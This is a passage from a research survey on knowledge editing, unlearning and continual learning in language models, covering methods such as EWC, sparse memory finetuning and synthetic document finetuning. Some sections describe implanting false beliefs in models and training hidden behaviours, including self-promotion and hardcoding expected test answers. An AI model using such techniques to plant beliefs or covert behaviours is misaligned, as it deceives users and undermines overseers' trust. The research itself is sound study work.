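LACUNA scatters the unwanted details randomly, so each value vector holds about the same share of them. These methods selected whole value vectors, so they could not have gained much by finding where the details are. The successful methods must have selected vectors by something else, perhaps which neurons are most active on the questions. This supports the claim in the paper's title better than the LoRA experiment does.

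The Intervention Score does not reliably perform best either. With later revision, it had a higher average than the selected rivals in all six NPO and SimNPO comparisons on LACUNA. With gradient difference, five of the eight rival methods did better, and Projected Causal scored 109.7 to its 102.6. Most of that gap came from birth cities. Someone choosing which weights to edit would have to test the choice with the loss and data they plan to use.

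### Room for a new fact

For insertion, experiments that planted knowledge in randomly chosen weights are a better guide than experiments that searched for where it was stored. Boglioni and colleagues tried planting it either in scattered individual weights or in whole neurons and attention heads. The models memorized about equally well both ways when each group of people was assigned 5% of the weights.

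The size of the region mattered more. When each group had 1% or 2% of the weights, neither the 1B nor the 7B model memorized enough to be usable. Models that could change all their weights memorized clearly more than those limited to 5%. Lee and colleagues also chose 10% for their planted region partly because the model needed to change that many weights to learn the authors well.

The share of the network that can change may matter more than the number of weights. A region with 2% of a 7B model's weights failed, while one with 5% of a 1B model's weights worked, even though the first was nearly three times larger (about 140 million weights versus 50 million). A different learning rate or longer training could also move the threshold, which Boglioni and colleagues did not study in detail.

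The chosen weights already held information, since the models had finished most of their pretraining. Adding the personal details still had little effect on four general benchmarks, apart from a four-point difference on one of them for the 7B model. The training mixture probably helped, because alongside 3.4 billion tokens of text and questions about the invented people, it included 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text that could update every weight. Besides weights that are free to change, a model may therefore also need continued training on ordinary text to retain what it has already learned.

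Adding facts this way takes more resources than ROME, but the editing results also suggest that the choice of layer is flexible. Hase and colleagues could write a false answer into almost any feed-forward layer of GPT-J. The main reason to prefer particular layers is that Guo and colleagues' edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions much better than edits elsewhere. Anyone inserting a fact would want it to carry over in the same way, so knowing roughly which layers to edit could help even without knowing where each fact is stored.

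Within those layers, the Intervention Score could be adapted to choose the weights. Its forget term would become the predicted rise in the probability of the new answer, and the penalties for damage could stay the same. This would not require knowing where the model stores anything. Qian and colleagues tested the score only for unlearning, and its small lead over random selection on TOFU suggests that random weights would be hard to beat.

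## Adding new facts without overwriting old ones

Inserting facts into randomly chosen weights does little harm if the model also trains on plenty of ordinary text. But a model that has to keep learning will reuse the same weights many times, and its developers may not want to repeat its old training with every update. Many continual learning methods therefore estimate which weights older knowledge depends on and steer new learning towards the others.

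### Elastic weight consolidation

An early method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained a network on task A and then added a penalty to the loss for task B:

$$\ell_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-a_i)^2$$

Here ℓ_B is the ordinary loss for task B, *a*ᵢ is the value of weight *i* after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. *F*ᵢ is the Fisher information of weight *i*, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of task A's answers. It is large if a small change to the weight would noticeably change those answers.

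The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring that is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A. With λ = 2, for example, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if its Fisher information is 50, but only 0.005 if its Fisher information is 0.5. Training on task B will therefore mostly change weights with low Fisher information.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. Ordinary training on a new task quickly damaged performance on the old one. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the old task but left the network too little freedom to learn the new one. With EWC, the network learned the new task and retained the old one. When networks learned ten Atari games in sequence, those trained ordinarily never mastered more than one at a time, whereas those trained with EWC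 could play several. In a 2025 replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues also found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

### The same measure in unlearning

The retain term in unlearning usually protects old knowledge by training on examples of it. EWC can protect it without those examples once the Fisher information is computed, which is useful when the old data is private or too large to keep.

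Unlearning researchers also use Fisher information to choose what to remove. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, compute it once on the forget set and once on all the training data. Their method, SSD, shrinks a weight if the first value is more than α times the second:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\beta\,\theta_i\ \ \text{if}\ F^{f}_i>\alpha F^{\text{all}}_i,\qquad \beta=\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F^{\text{all}}_i}{F^{f}_i},\,1\right)$$

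With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with values of 50 on the forget set and 1 on all the data shrinks to 2% of its size. A weight with values of 50 and 40 does not change, because it is almost as important for the rest of the data. On image classifiers, SSD performed about as well as methods that retrain on the retained images.

Researchers have since applied the same contrast to language models. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) chooses whole layers to edit using the ratio of the forget gradient's size to the retain gradient's size.

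### Memory layers

In an ordinary feed-forward layer, each weight helps process a great variety of text, so every choice of weights is a compromise. A memory layer replaces the feed-forward layer with a much larger table of keys and values, of which each token uses only a few. It turns the token's activation into a query **q** and computes

$$I=\operatorname{top-}k\,(K\mathbf{q}),\qquad \mathbf{s}=\operatorname{softmax}(K_I\mathbf{q}),\qquad \mathbf{y}=\mathbf{s}V_I$$

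Each slot in the layer consists of a key and its value. The layer finds the *k* keys that best match the query, turns their match scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted sum of their values. An input-dependent gate then adjusts the result before it joins the residual stream.

Comparing every query with a million keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by building each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys give 1,024 × 1,024 combinations, or about a million keys. The layer searches each list separately and combines the best matches, so it makes about 2,000 half-key comparisons instead of a million full-key ones.

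In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) found that the extra slots mainly helped with factual questions. A model with 134 million ordinary parameters scored 7.7 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA without memory layers and 18.8 with them, slightly above an ordinary model almost three times its size. But replacing more than about three feed-forward layers with memory layers made the models worse, so the two kinds of layer seem to complement each other.

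### Sparse memory finetuning

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses memory layers to add facts. Training every slot that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some of those slots are used for general tasks such as predicting grammar. The method therefore updates only the slots that the new material activates often and other text activates rarely.

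It ranks slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words characteristic of a document. For slot *i*, the score is

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\ln\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}$$

where *c*(*i*) is how often the current batch of training text accesses the slot, |*B*| is the number of background batches, and *n*(*i*) is how many of those batches access it at least once. The background batches stand for the knowledge to preserve. Here is an example with 1,000 accesses in the current batch and 999 background batches:

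| Slot | Accesses in the current batch | Background batches that use it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9 | 0.02 × ln 100 = 0.092 |
| B | 50 | 999 | 0.05 × ln 1 = 0 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0.005 × ln 1,000 = 0.035 |

The batch uses slot B most, but the method doesn't change it because all other text uses it most too. Slot A scores highest because the batch uses it fairly often and other text rarely does.

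The method then trains the values of the *t* highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else, including the keys. The other slots still contribute to the model's prediction, but a mask blocks their gradients, as in gradient routing. Gradient routing assigns weights to topics in advance, while this mask applies to table rows and changes with every batch.

Lin and colleagues used a model with 1.3 billion parameters, pretrained with a memory layer in place of the feed-forward layer in the 12th of its 22 blocks. The memory table had a million slots, and each of four heads read 32 slots per token. They taught the model 1,000 TriviaQA questions rewritten as statements, one fact at a time. Each fact was presented as a batch of 64 paraphrases, and training updated 500 slots per batch. The background was 1,000 batches of general web text.

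Forgetting was measured on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Answers were scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. After the model learned the new facts, its F1 fell by 89% with full finetuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods in this comparison.

Experiments that varied the slot selection support the explanation. Training all the accessed slots taught the model about as much as training the top 500 but caused more forgetting. Ranking 500 slots by their use in the current batch alone, without the background term, also caused more forgetting. With only 50 slots, leaving out the background term hurt learning as well. Using TriviaQA itself as the background caused significantly more forgetting than using general web text.

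The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, accounts for part of the gap. Lin and colleagues first used AdamW for every method, and sparse memory finetuning already caused less forgetting than the others. Switching it to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduced forgetting further. AdamW's momentum can keep changing a slot after the mask has excluded it, and its weight decay can shrink slots that the batch never used.

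In the headline figures, sparse memory finetuning uses SGD and the other methods use AdamW. When LoRA also used SGD, its best run reached an F1 of 0.58 on the new facts, and its NaturalQuestions score fell from about 0.14 to 0.09, a loss of roughly a third instead of the 71% with AdamW. But it still learned less than sparse memory finetuning, which passed 0.7. Full finetuning with SGD reached 0.65 but lost almost all of its NaturalQuestions score.

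Lin and colleagues also found that a fact can be spread over hundreds of slots, but that answering a question about it often requires training far fewer. The paraphrases of a fact and the matching question typically all accessed the same 100 to 500 slots. For a fact about a swimmer's four-year ban, they shared 477 slots, but updating 25 per batch was enough.

In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages and rewritten versions of each. It learned the target answers equally well with every method, but sparse memory finetuning again caused much less forgetting. Both tests involve facts that a system could look up in a document store. Lin and colleagues leave skills such as coding to future work.

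### Adding memory to an existing model

Few developers want to pretrain a new model to get a memory layer. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) instead replaced three feed-forward layers in an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, with memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general conversations to repair it before teaching it new facts.

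They also proposed a second slot score, based on KL divergence. If *p*(*i*) is the slot's share of accesses in the current batch and *q*(*i*) is its share in the background, the score is

$$\text{score}_{\text{KL}}(i)=p(i)\,\ln\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

KL scoring can select slots that TF-IDF rules out. Slot B in the example has 5% of the accesses in the current batch. If it has 0.5% of the background accesses, its KL score is 0.05 × ln 10 = 0.115, even though every background batch uses it. Goyal and colleagues estimated *q* from the number of background batches that used each slot, so their estimate doesn't capture how heavily those batches used it. In their tests, TF-IDF preserved NaturalQuestions better when the model learned from TriviaQA, but KL worked better with SimpleQA, another set of factual questions.

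A month later, the same team ran a more careful comparison in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They counted individual background accesses and tried keeping the original feed-forward layers, adding the memory's output to the layers' output. They trained each version on 60,000 four-option medical exam questions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

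| Method | Medical questions | Perplexity | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces layers, TF-IDF | 35.5% | 16.5 | 20.7% |
| Memory replaces layers, KL | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Memory added, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Memory added, KL | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Replacing the layers harmed the model far more than it helped, probably because the original layers held knowledge that the brief repair could not restore. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by including the memory layer from the start of pretraining. Adding memory alongside the original layers preserved the model well, but the TF-IDF version learned almost nothing. Letting the model adjust the strength of the memory branch raised that version's score to 36.9%, with slightly more forgetting.

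These results support the method less strongly than Lin and colleagues' own. Added memory with KL improved the medical score by only about half as much as LoRA did, and a gentler LoRA run might also have forgotten less. Gupta and colleagues tested only one LoRA setting, whereas Lin and colleagues varied the settings of every method and found sparse memory finetuning gave the best trade-off throughout. Gupta and colleagues also say they could not separate the effect of updating few slots from that of the first round of training.

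### Tables addressed by the words themselves

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, a newer design that doesn't search for matching keys. It applies a fixed formula to the last few tokens (an n-gram) to compute which table rows to read. A gate then sets how much of the result to use, depending on the context. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that the released model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such tables in two of its blocks.

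Because the address depends only on the text, an editor can work out in advance which rows the model will read for a given prompt. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) wrote each personal fact into about 16 rows. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, this left the loss on unrelated text unchanged to four decimal places, while storing the same facts with LoRA more than tripled it. The LoRA result looks unusually bad, perhaps because the training data contained only the personal facts and no ordinary text to protect the rest of the model. But the table's advantage has a clear cause, since changing a row cannot affect the model's output on text for which it never reads that row.

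Fixed addresses can fail on paraphrases, because the model may read different rows when the wording changes. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Writability and the Pathway*, attached new, untrained tables to GPT-2 and wrote 50 invented facts into them. The model reproduced every training sentence, but its responses to questions about the same facts contained the right answer only 5.3% of the time.

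Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, address this by generating several phrasings of each fact and updating all their rows together. Like ROME, the method first finds the change in the layer's output that produces the new answer. It then solves for the row updates U:

$$\min_U\ \lVert AU-B\rVert^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\lVert\mathbf{u}_j\rVert^2$$

Each row of A lists the table rows that the model reads for one phrasing, and B holds the desired changes. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or common n-grams because the model is more likely to read their rows when processing unrelated text. This resembles EWC's penalty but uses frequency of use instead of Fisher information. Suppose the model reads a rare row with λ = 0.1 and a common one with λ = 1 for the same phrasing, and their updates should add up to 1. The solution changes the rare row by 0.83 and the common row by 0.08.

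The table compares results, in percent, after 2,000 CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite. MoEEdit changes the model's feed-forward experts. Row finetuning trains the table rows that the model reads at the subject's last token in the original prompt.

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
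| Row finetuning | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Row finetuning preserved unrelated facts just as well as EngramEdit, so most of the protection comes from editing only those rows. Removing the special penalty for common n-grams lowered the average of the three scores only from 93.9 to 93.4. Solving for each phrasing separately lowered it to 77.4, so coordinating the updates mattered much more. In sparse memory finetuning, by contrast, checking how often other text used a slot clearly reduced forgetting. The penalty may matter less in an n-gram table because most of the rows are already reserved for specific wording.

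### Shared and borrowed ideas

The TF-IDF slot score and SSD both identify weights that matter much more to the chosen data than to other data. The chosen data is the new material for insertion and the forget set for unlearning. Both methods can summarize the other data once and reuse that summary for later updates.

Like MemFlex and WAGLE, SSD measures a weight's importance by using gradients to estimate how much changing that weight would affect the model's answers. TF-IDF only counts how often each slot is accessed, which takes less compute but is cruder, because an access counts the same whether the slot supplies most of the layer's output or almost none of it.

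Several of these methods draw on EWC. Foster and colleagues cite it for using Fisher information to measure importance, and *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes SSD as inspired by it. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) uses EWC directly, along with another continual learning technique, replay of generated examples, to make generative models forget chosen concepts. Lin and colleagues say their method uses a similar idea to EWC.

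In these cases, unlearning research borrowed from work on adding knowledge, with no sign of borrowing in the other direction. Lin and colleagues took their score from document search and their architecture from earlier memory layers, and neither their paper nor the two follow-ups cite any unlearning research. EngramEdit builds on the fact editors ROME and MEMIT.

### Deleting through the same slots

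*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, warns that nobody can delete a fact from a weight matrix the way they can delete a row from a database. Memory tables come closer. When Cai and colleagues switched off the row updates for one edited fact at a time, the new answer mostly disappeared, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen updates had no effect. This is good evidence that the edited rows carried the new fact.

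*Engram Injection* (2026) tested deletion with the invented authors from TOFU. Recall of the forget set rose from 0.01 to 0.98 after the researchers added the facts to a bank of removable memory units, and fell back to 0.01 when they removed the relevant units. Recall of the other authors stayed at 0.97. *Co-LMLM* (2026) also passed TOFU's forgetting test by deleting entries from a learned memory outside the model.

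These experiments remove facts whose storage locations the researchers already knew. Knowing the locations makes insertion reversible, but it doesn't solve the usual unlearning problem, where the fact comes from pretraining and nobody recorded where it was stored. When Cai and colleagues switched off an edit, the model again ranked the original answer above the new one, so the edit had hidden the old fact without erasing it.

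One could test sparse memory finetuning on this harder problem by using the forget set as the current batch and the retain set as the background. Neither Lin and colleagues nor the follow-up studies tested this. Clearing the highest-scoring slots might not remove a fact, because it can be spread over hundreds of slots and may also be stored in the model's ordinary layers.

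## How well inserted knowledge is used and defended

Most tests of editing and insertion ask a model for the new fact, either in the original words or in a paraphrase. A model can pass them and still fail to use the fact when it writes code, or drop it as soon as someone objects. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues) questions whether high editing scores show a real change in a model's memory, because the usual benchmarks check its output only under particular prompts. If a tool for finding and changing facts can also insert real knowledge, the model should pass harder tests of the inserted facts.

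### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in a model by three methods: prompting, AlphaEdit and finetuning on synthetic documents. They then measured belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They tested three properties:

1. Generality, or whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. If the fact is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.
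2. Robustness, or whether the model keeps to the fact when challenged. The researchers told the model that its recent finetuning had included something false, asked it to find errors in text based on the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.
3. Internal representation, or whether the model's activations treat the fact as true. A linear probe trained on 200 unrelated true and false statements had to classify the implanted claim as true and the original one as false.

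The Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs, so the result of a test for an inserted belief depends largely on which tendencies it measures.

The 24 false facts ranged from plausible news to obvious nonsense:

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
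| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until age three or four |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad government failed |

In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.

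### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning inserts a claim by training on many generated documents that take it to be true. Slocum and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, think of specific ideas for each type, write the documents, and then criticize and revise them.
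3. Put a short tag in front of each document and leave it out of the training loss. Add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both measures make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated answers.
4. Finetune the model with LoRA on the resulting 40,000 synthetic and 40,000 ordinary documents, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

The method doesn't locate the old fact or choose weights for the new one, but it needs far more data than an edit does. Each synthetic document has about 500 tokens, and the full set for one fact has 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. The model usually began to accept a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

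Slocum and colleagues show most of the comparison in charts without exact values, but the pattern is clear:

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | Mostly succeeded | Mostly failed | Mostly succeeded, less so on egregious facts |
| Resistance to challenge | Dropped sharply | Failed | Held, except on some egregious facts |
| Standard truth probe | Mostly fooled it | Mostly failed | Mostly fooled it, except on the most egregious facts |
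| Stricter truth probe | Detected | Detected | Fooled it on all after-cutoff facts and three of five before-cutoff facts |

The stricter probe came from a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model, then trained probes to find any direction that separated true from false, including among the implanted facts. If such a probe detects an implanted false fact, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web text does, and the probe seems to have partly relied on that difference.

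The results for events after the cutoff are weaker evidence than those for the other grades, because many of these false versions were already plausible to the unedited model. Across all 24 facts, the probability the unedited model gave to the false answer predicted success fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. A model could also use a fact that contradicted basic knowledge in one setting and reject it in another. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

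Giving Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens to think had almost no effect on the implanted facts, and the model changed its position during its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

Document variety mattered most for generality. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of one description, it answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it used the fact much less in related tasks. Ordinary editing benchmarks would not have shown this difference.

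The rank of the weight change mattered less. A rank-1 LoRA update implanted facts poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. ROME's update also has rank one, but it changes a single matrix and comes from one prompt, whereas LoRA normally changes many matrices. The experiment does not separate the effect of the extra matrices from that of the documents.

### Was the test fair to AlphaEdit?

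AlphaEdit changes the output for one subject's key, so each edit must specify a subject, an old object and a new object. Slocum and colleagues were implanting whole narratives, so they split each description into single-sentence claims and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite them in that form.

Many claims fitted badly, such as the claim that a 2022 amendment on abortion in Kansas had passed by 52% to 48%. If the edit said only "the amendment", the model could not connect it with the other claims. If the edit included the full context, the activation at the end of the subject mixed the amendment with everything before it, which made a poor key. Writing more versions of each claim did not consistently help.

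The implementation may also have put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. The paper describes changing the first matrix of a single feed-forward layer, whereas AlphaEdit normally changes the second matrix in several layers. The researchers estimated the protected directions from 20,000 text samples, a fifth of the number AlphaEdit's developers used. The paper may have named the wrong matrix by mistake, but the description leaves some doubt about how well the editor was working.

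The experiment is good evidence that AlphaEdit cannot implant a complicated story, but weaker evidence that it cannot implant simple facts. A fairer test would give AlphaEdit one-sentence facts of the kind it was built for and check whether the model uses them.

### Ripple effects

When a fact changes, some related facts should change with it. These consequences are called ripple effects. *ChainEdit* (2025) gives the example of a model edited to name Carol as Alice's father. The model still names Rose as Alice's mother, although the family records imply that it should now name Mary, Carol's spouse.

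RippleEdits, a benchmark introduced by Cohen and colleagues, contains questions of this kind. *SUIT* (2025) reports AlphaEdit's results on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The model recognized every edited subject under its other names, but it correctly answered only 21% of questions about logical consequences and 48% of questions that combine the new fact with another fact about the new answer. If the edit moved Lyon to Italy, a question of the second type might be what the capital of Lyon's country is. AlphaEdit, MEMIT and the paper's own method all scored zero on questions that reach the edited subject through another one, such as the birth country of someone born in Lyon. Because all three scored zero, the questions or the scoring may be partly responsible.

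Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both wanted and unwanted changes in GPT-J. Averaged over five editors, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed took the correct new answer, while 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same lost their correct answer. The figures for AlphaEdit were 66.8% and 71.2%. These are much better than the SUIT result on facts that should change and much worse on facts that should not. The results probably differ because the two studies chose related facts differently, so neither study gives a general failure rate.

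An edit spreads to similar keys, whether or not the facts are logically related, which helps explain both kinds of error. Because the key identifies only the subject, changing the output for "Alice" can disturb anything the model says about Alice, but may hardly affect a consequence about someone else. Huang and colleagues found that edits damaged more facts when the keys to preserve were densely packed or close to the edited one, though this is only a correlation.

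ChainEdit uses logical rules to work out which other facts should change when one fact is edited, then edits them all together. It covers only the consequences that someone has a rule for, and rules have exceptions. For example, a child's mother is not always the father's spouse. No practical list of rules would cover indirect consequences such as the effect of a baking temperature on a bakery's maintenance budget.

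Synthetic documents can cover many more consequences of a false fact, which may be part of why they work. They are written from a description that includes implications of the fact, so they may state some of the conclusions the model is later tested on. Slocum and colleagues' results therefore show that the model can use the fact widely, but not how many of the consequences it inferred itself.

### Damage from many edits

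A useful insertion method also has to work repeatedly. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in rounds of 100. The model stayed stable for about ten rounds and then collapsed almost completely. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that models edited with earlier methods lost nearly all general language ability within about 4,000 edits.

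The success rate of the edits can hide this damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then tested it on unedited facts. In one test, each question came with three documents: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading.

| Method | MMLU | Correct answers with documents |
|---|---|---|
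| No edits | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| Gentle LoRA finetuning | 62.8% | 47.1% |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 45.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 2.9% |

AlphaEdit lowered the model's MMLU score almost to chance, although every edit still succeeded. MEMIT did the same to another model, Mistral-7B. Anand used fewer text samples than usual to estimate what the editing methods should protect, which may have made the damage worse.

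The LoRA result is more surprising, because the model became worse at judging which documents to trust even though its exam score did not change. Random weight changes of a similar size had almost no effect on this judgment. The LoRA model's perplexity on ordinary text also roughly tripled, but random changes that raised perplexity nearly as much did less harm to its judgment of documents. Inserting new knowledge can therefore interfere with how a model uses other information, even when it leaves other facts in place.

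Local edits do not always cause collapse. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AlphaEdit and MEMIT failed on Llama 3 after about 2,000 sequential edits, but that editing still worked well when they solved for 10,000 edits together. They attribute the difference to how far the weights can drift.

A model with one weight shows the idea. Let *C* be the strength of the old knowledge, and suppose that every edit has a key of 1 and pushes the weight in the same direction with a residual of 1. After *t* edits, the total change is

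$$\underbrace{\frac{t}{C+1}}_{\text{earlier edits ignored}}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{C+i}}_{\text{earlier edits counted}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{t}{C+t}}_{\text{all edits solved together}}$$

With *C* = 10 and 1,000 edits, the three formulas give about 91, 4.6 and 0.99. MEMIT, used one edit at a time, follows the first formula and takes an equally large step each time. AlphaEdit accounts for the keys of earlier edits, so its steps shrink, but it never revises the steps it has already taken. Solving for all the edits together keeps the total below 1. These totals are a worst case, since real edits push in many directions and partly cancel.

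Liu and colleagues derived an update that corrects the earlier steps with each new edit. Apart from rounding errors, it gives the same weights as solving for all the edits together, and it stores a running matrix instead of a record of every edit. The method in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* also kept a model usable through 20,877 edits. Better algorithms can apparently prevent much of the damage from repeated edits, but a stable model may still fail to use the new facts.

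### Side effects of synthetic documents

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that document training can, as a side effect, make a model worse at telling what is real. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents meant to give it hidden behaviours, such as promoting itself. Afterwards the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Its estimates rose similarly for companies that the researchers had invented and left out of the documents.

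Putting a tag in front of each document, as Slocum and colleagues did, roughly halved the model's belief in fictional and invented things, but also weakened the behaviours. Nutter and colleagues' alternative, grafting, trains the LoRA update on the base model, before it has learned to act as a chatbot, and then adds the update to the finished chatbot, as in task arithmetic. With grafting, the probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real rose only to 25%. In a test, grafting installed five false facts slightly less strongly than ordinary document training, scoring 82 against 93, but avoided 73% of the confusion about invented things.

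Retraining for every fact is also slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. Each training document assumed a false fact, which was stated in the prompt before it. The researchers then put new facts in the prompt and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

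The model's weights store a general habit of treating marked text as knowledge, while the fact itself stays in the prompt. On some questions about a fact's consequences, this model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact. It gave way more easily than they did when users pushed back, and it more often attributed its knowledge of events after its cutoff to the prompt, but it kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones. A model can therefore use a new fact widely without dedicating any weights to it, though separate training still makes the fact easier to defend.

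### Adding a skill

A skill such as a language or a programming technique is harder to insert than a fact, because it has no single subject or answer for an editor like AlphaEdit to work with. No published work seems to show such an editor adding a skill. Success looks unlikely, because AlphaEdit has trouble even with a fact that has several connected parts.

Researchers have added skills to chosen parts of a model, as with BAR's code expert and GRAM's Lisp module, but they did so by training large modules on many examples. They chose where each skill would go, and the model learned the skill itself from the training data. The sparse memory finetuning paper tests its method only on facts.

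Synthetic documents can change behaviour as well as beliefs. Nutter and colleagues used them to train behaviours including writing code that passes tests by hardcoding the expected answers. But a capable model can already write such code, so the documents mainly change when it does. A document describing a technique the model cannot perform might teach it facts about the technique but not the ability to perform it.

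The difference between breaking and building a skill is easiest to see in a skill with several steps. To write a recursive function, which solves a problem by calling itself on smaller versions of it, a model has to notice that the problem contains smaller copies of itself, choose a stopping case, write the call, combine the results and get the syntax right. If the steps succeed independently with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₅, the whole skill succeeds with probability

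$$P=p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5$$

If all five steps each work 95% of the time, the function is right about 77% of the time. If any one step always fails, so does the function. If a model performs each step correctly only 20% of the time, it succeeds in about 0.03% of attempts, and raising one step to 95% increases this only to 0.15%. The other four steps must also improve before the model becomes useful.

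Breaking a step is also easier than building one, because many changes will break it, as RMU's random vectors do, but few will produce an output the next step can use.

Real skills are less fragile than this formula implies, because a model may have several ways to perform the same step. Even a fact can survive this way. One model that seemed to have forgotten which athletes played basketball could still answer multiple-choice questions about them.

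A small update can also restore a skill if most of the steps still work. Surviving knowledge may likewise explain why a model treated with RMU to remove biology relearned the subject much faster than a model trained without the biology articles learned it.

A local update is therefore most likely to work in a model that lacks only one step. Causal tracing cannot find that step in a model that has never had the skill. A related model with the skill could serve as a guide, but someone would still have to train the missing step.

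## Automated unlearning research and its use for insertion

People designed nearly all the unlearning and editing methods described so far, but AI systems have begun to do some of this work. Unlearning research suits automation because a computer can train a model with a proposed method, score the model on a benchmark and use the result to guide the next proposal. If methods found this way also help people add knowledge to models, automation could speed up research on both unlearning and insertion.

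### EvoMU: a model that writes unlearning losses

*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, to write unlearning losses as Python code. Each loss can use only the average log-probability per token of the answers to forget and the answers to keep, under both the model in training and the original model. The losses have no access to activations or gradients, so the search cannot discover a new locator or a method like RMU.

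The search works in four steps:

1. The language model writes ten losses and recommends a training length for each. The program discards any that fail to run.
2. The program trains LoRA matrices on the target model with each loss, merges them into the weights and scores the result. Forgetting and general usefulness each count for half the score.
3. The language model sees the code, training curves and scores of the best five losses and writes five variations on each.
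4. The program trains and scores these 25, keeps the best three and asks for ten variations on each.

One run therefore tests 10 + 25 + 30 = 65 losses, which takes 10 to 20 hours on two GPUs. For WMDP, the search chose

$$\ell=1.5\,(z_f-z_f^{0})-(z_r-z_r^{0})$$

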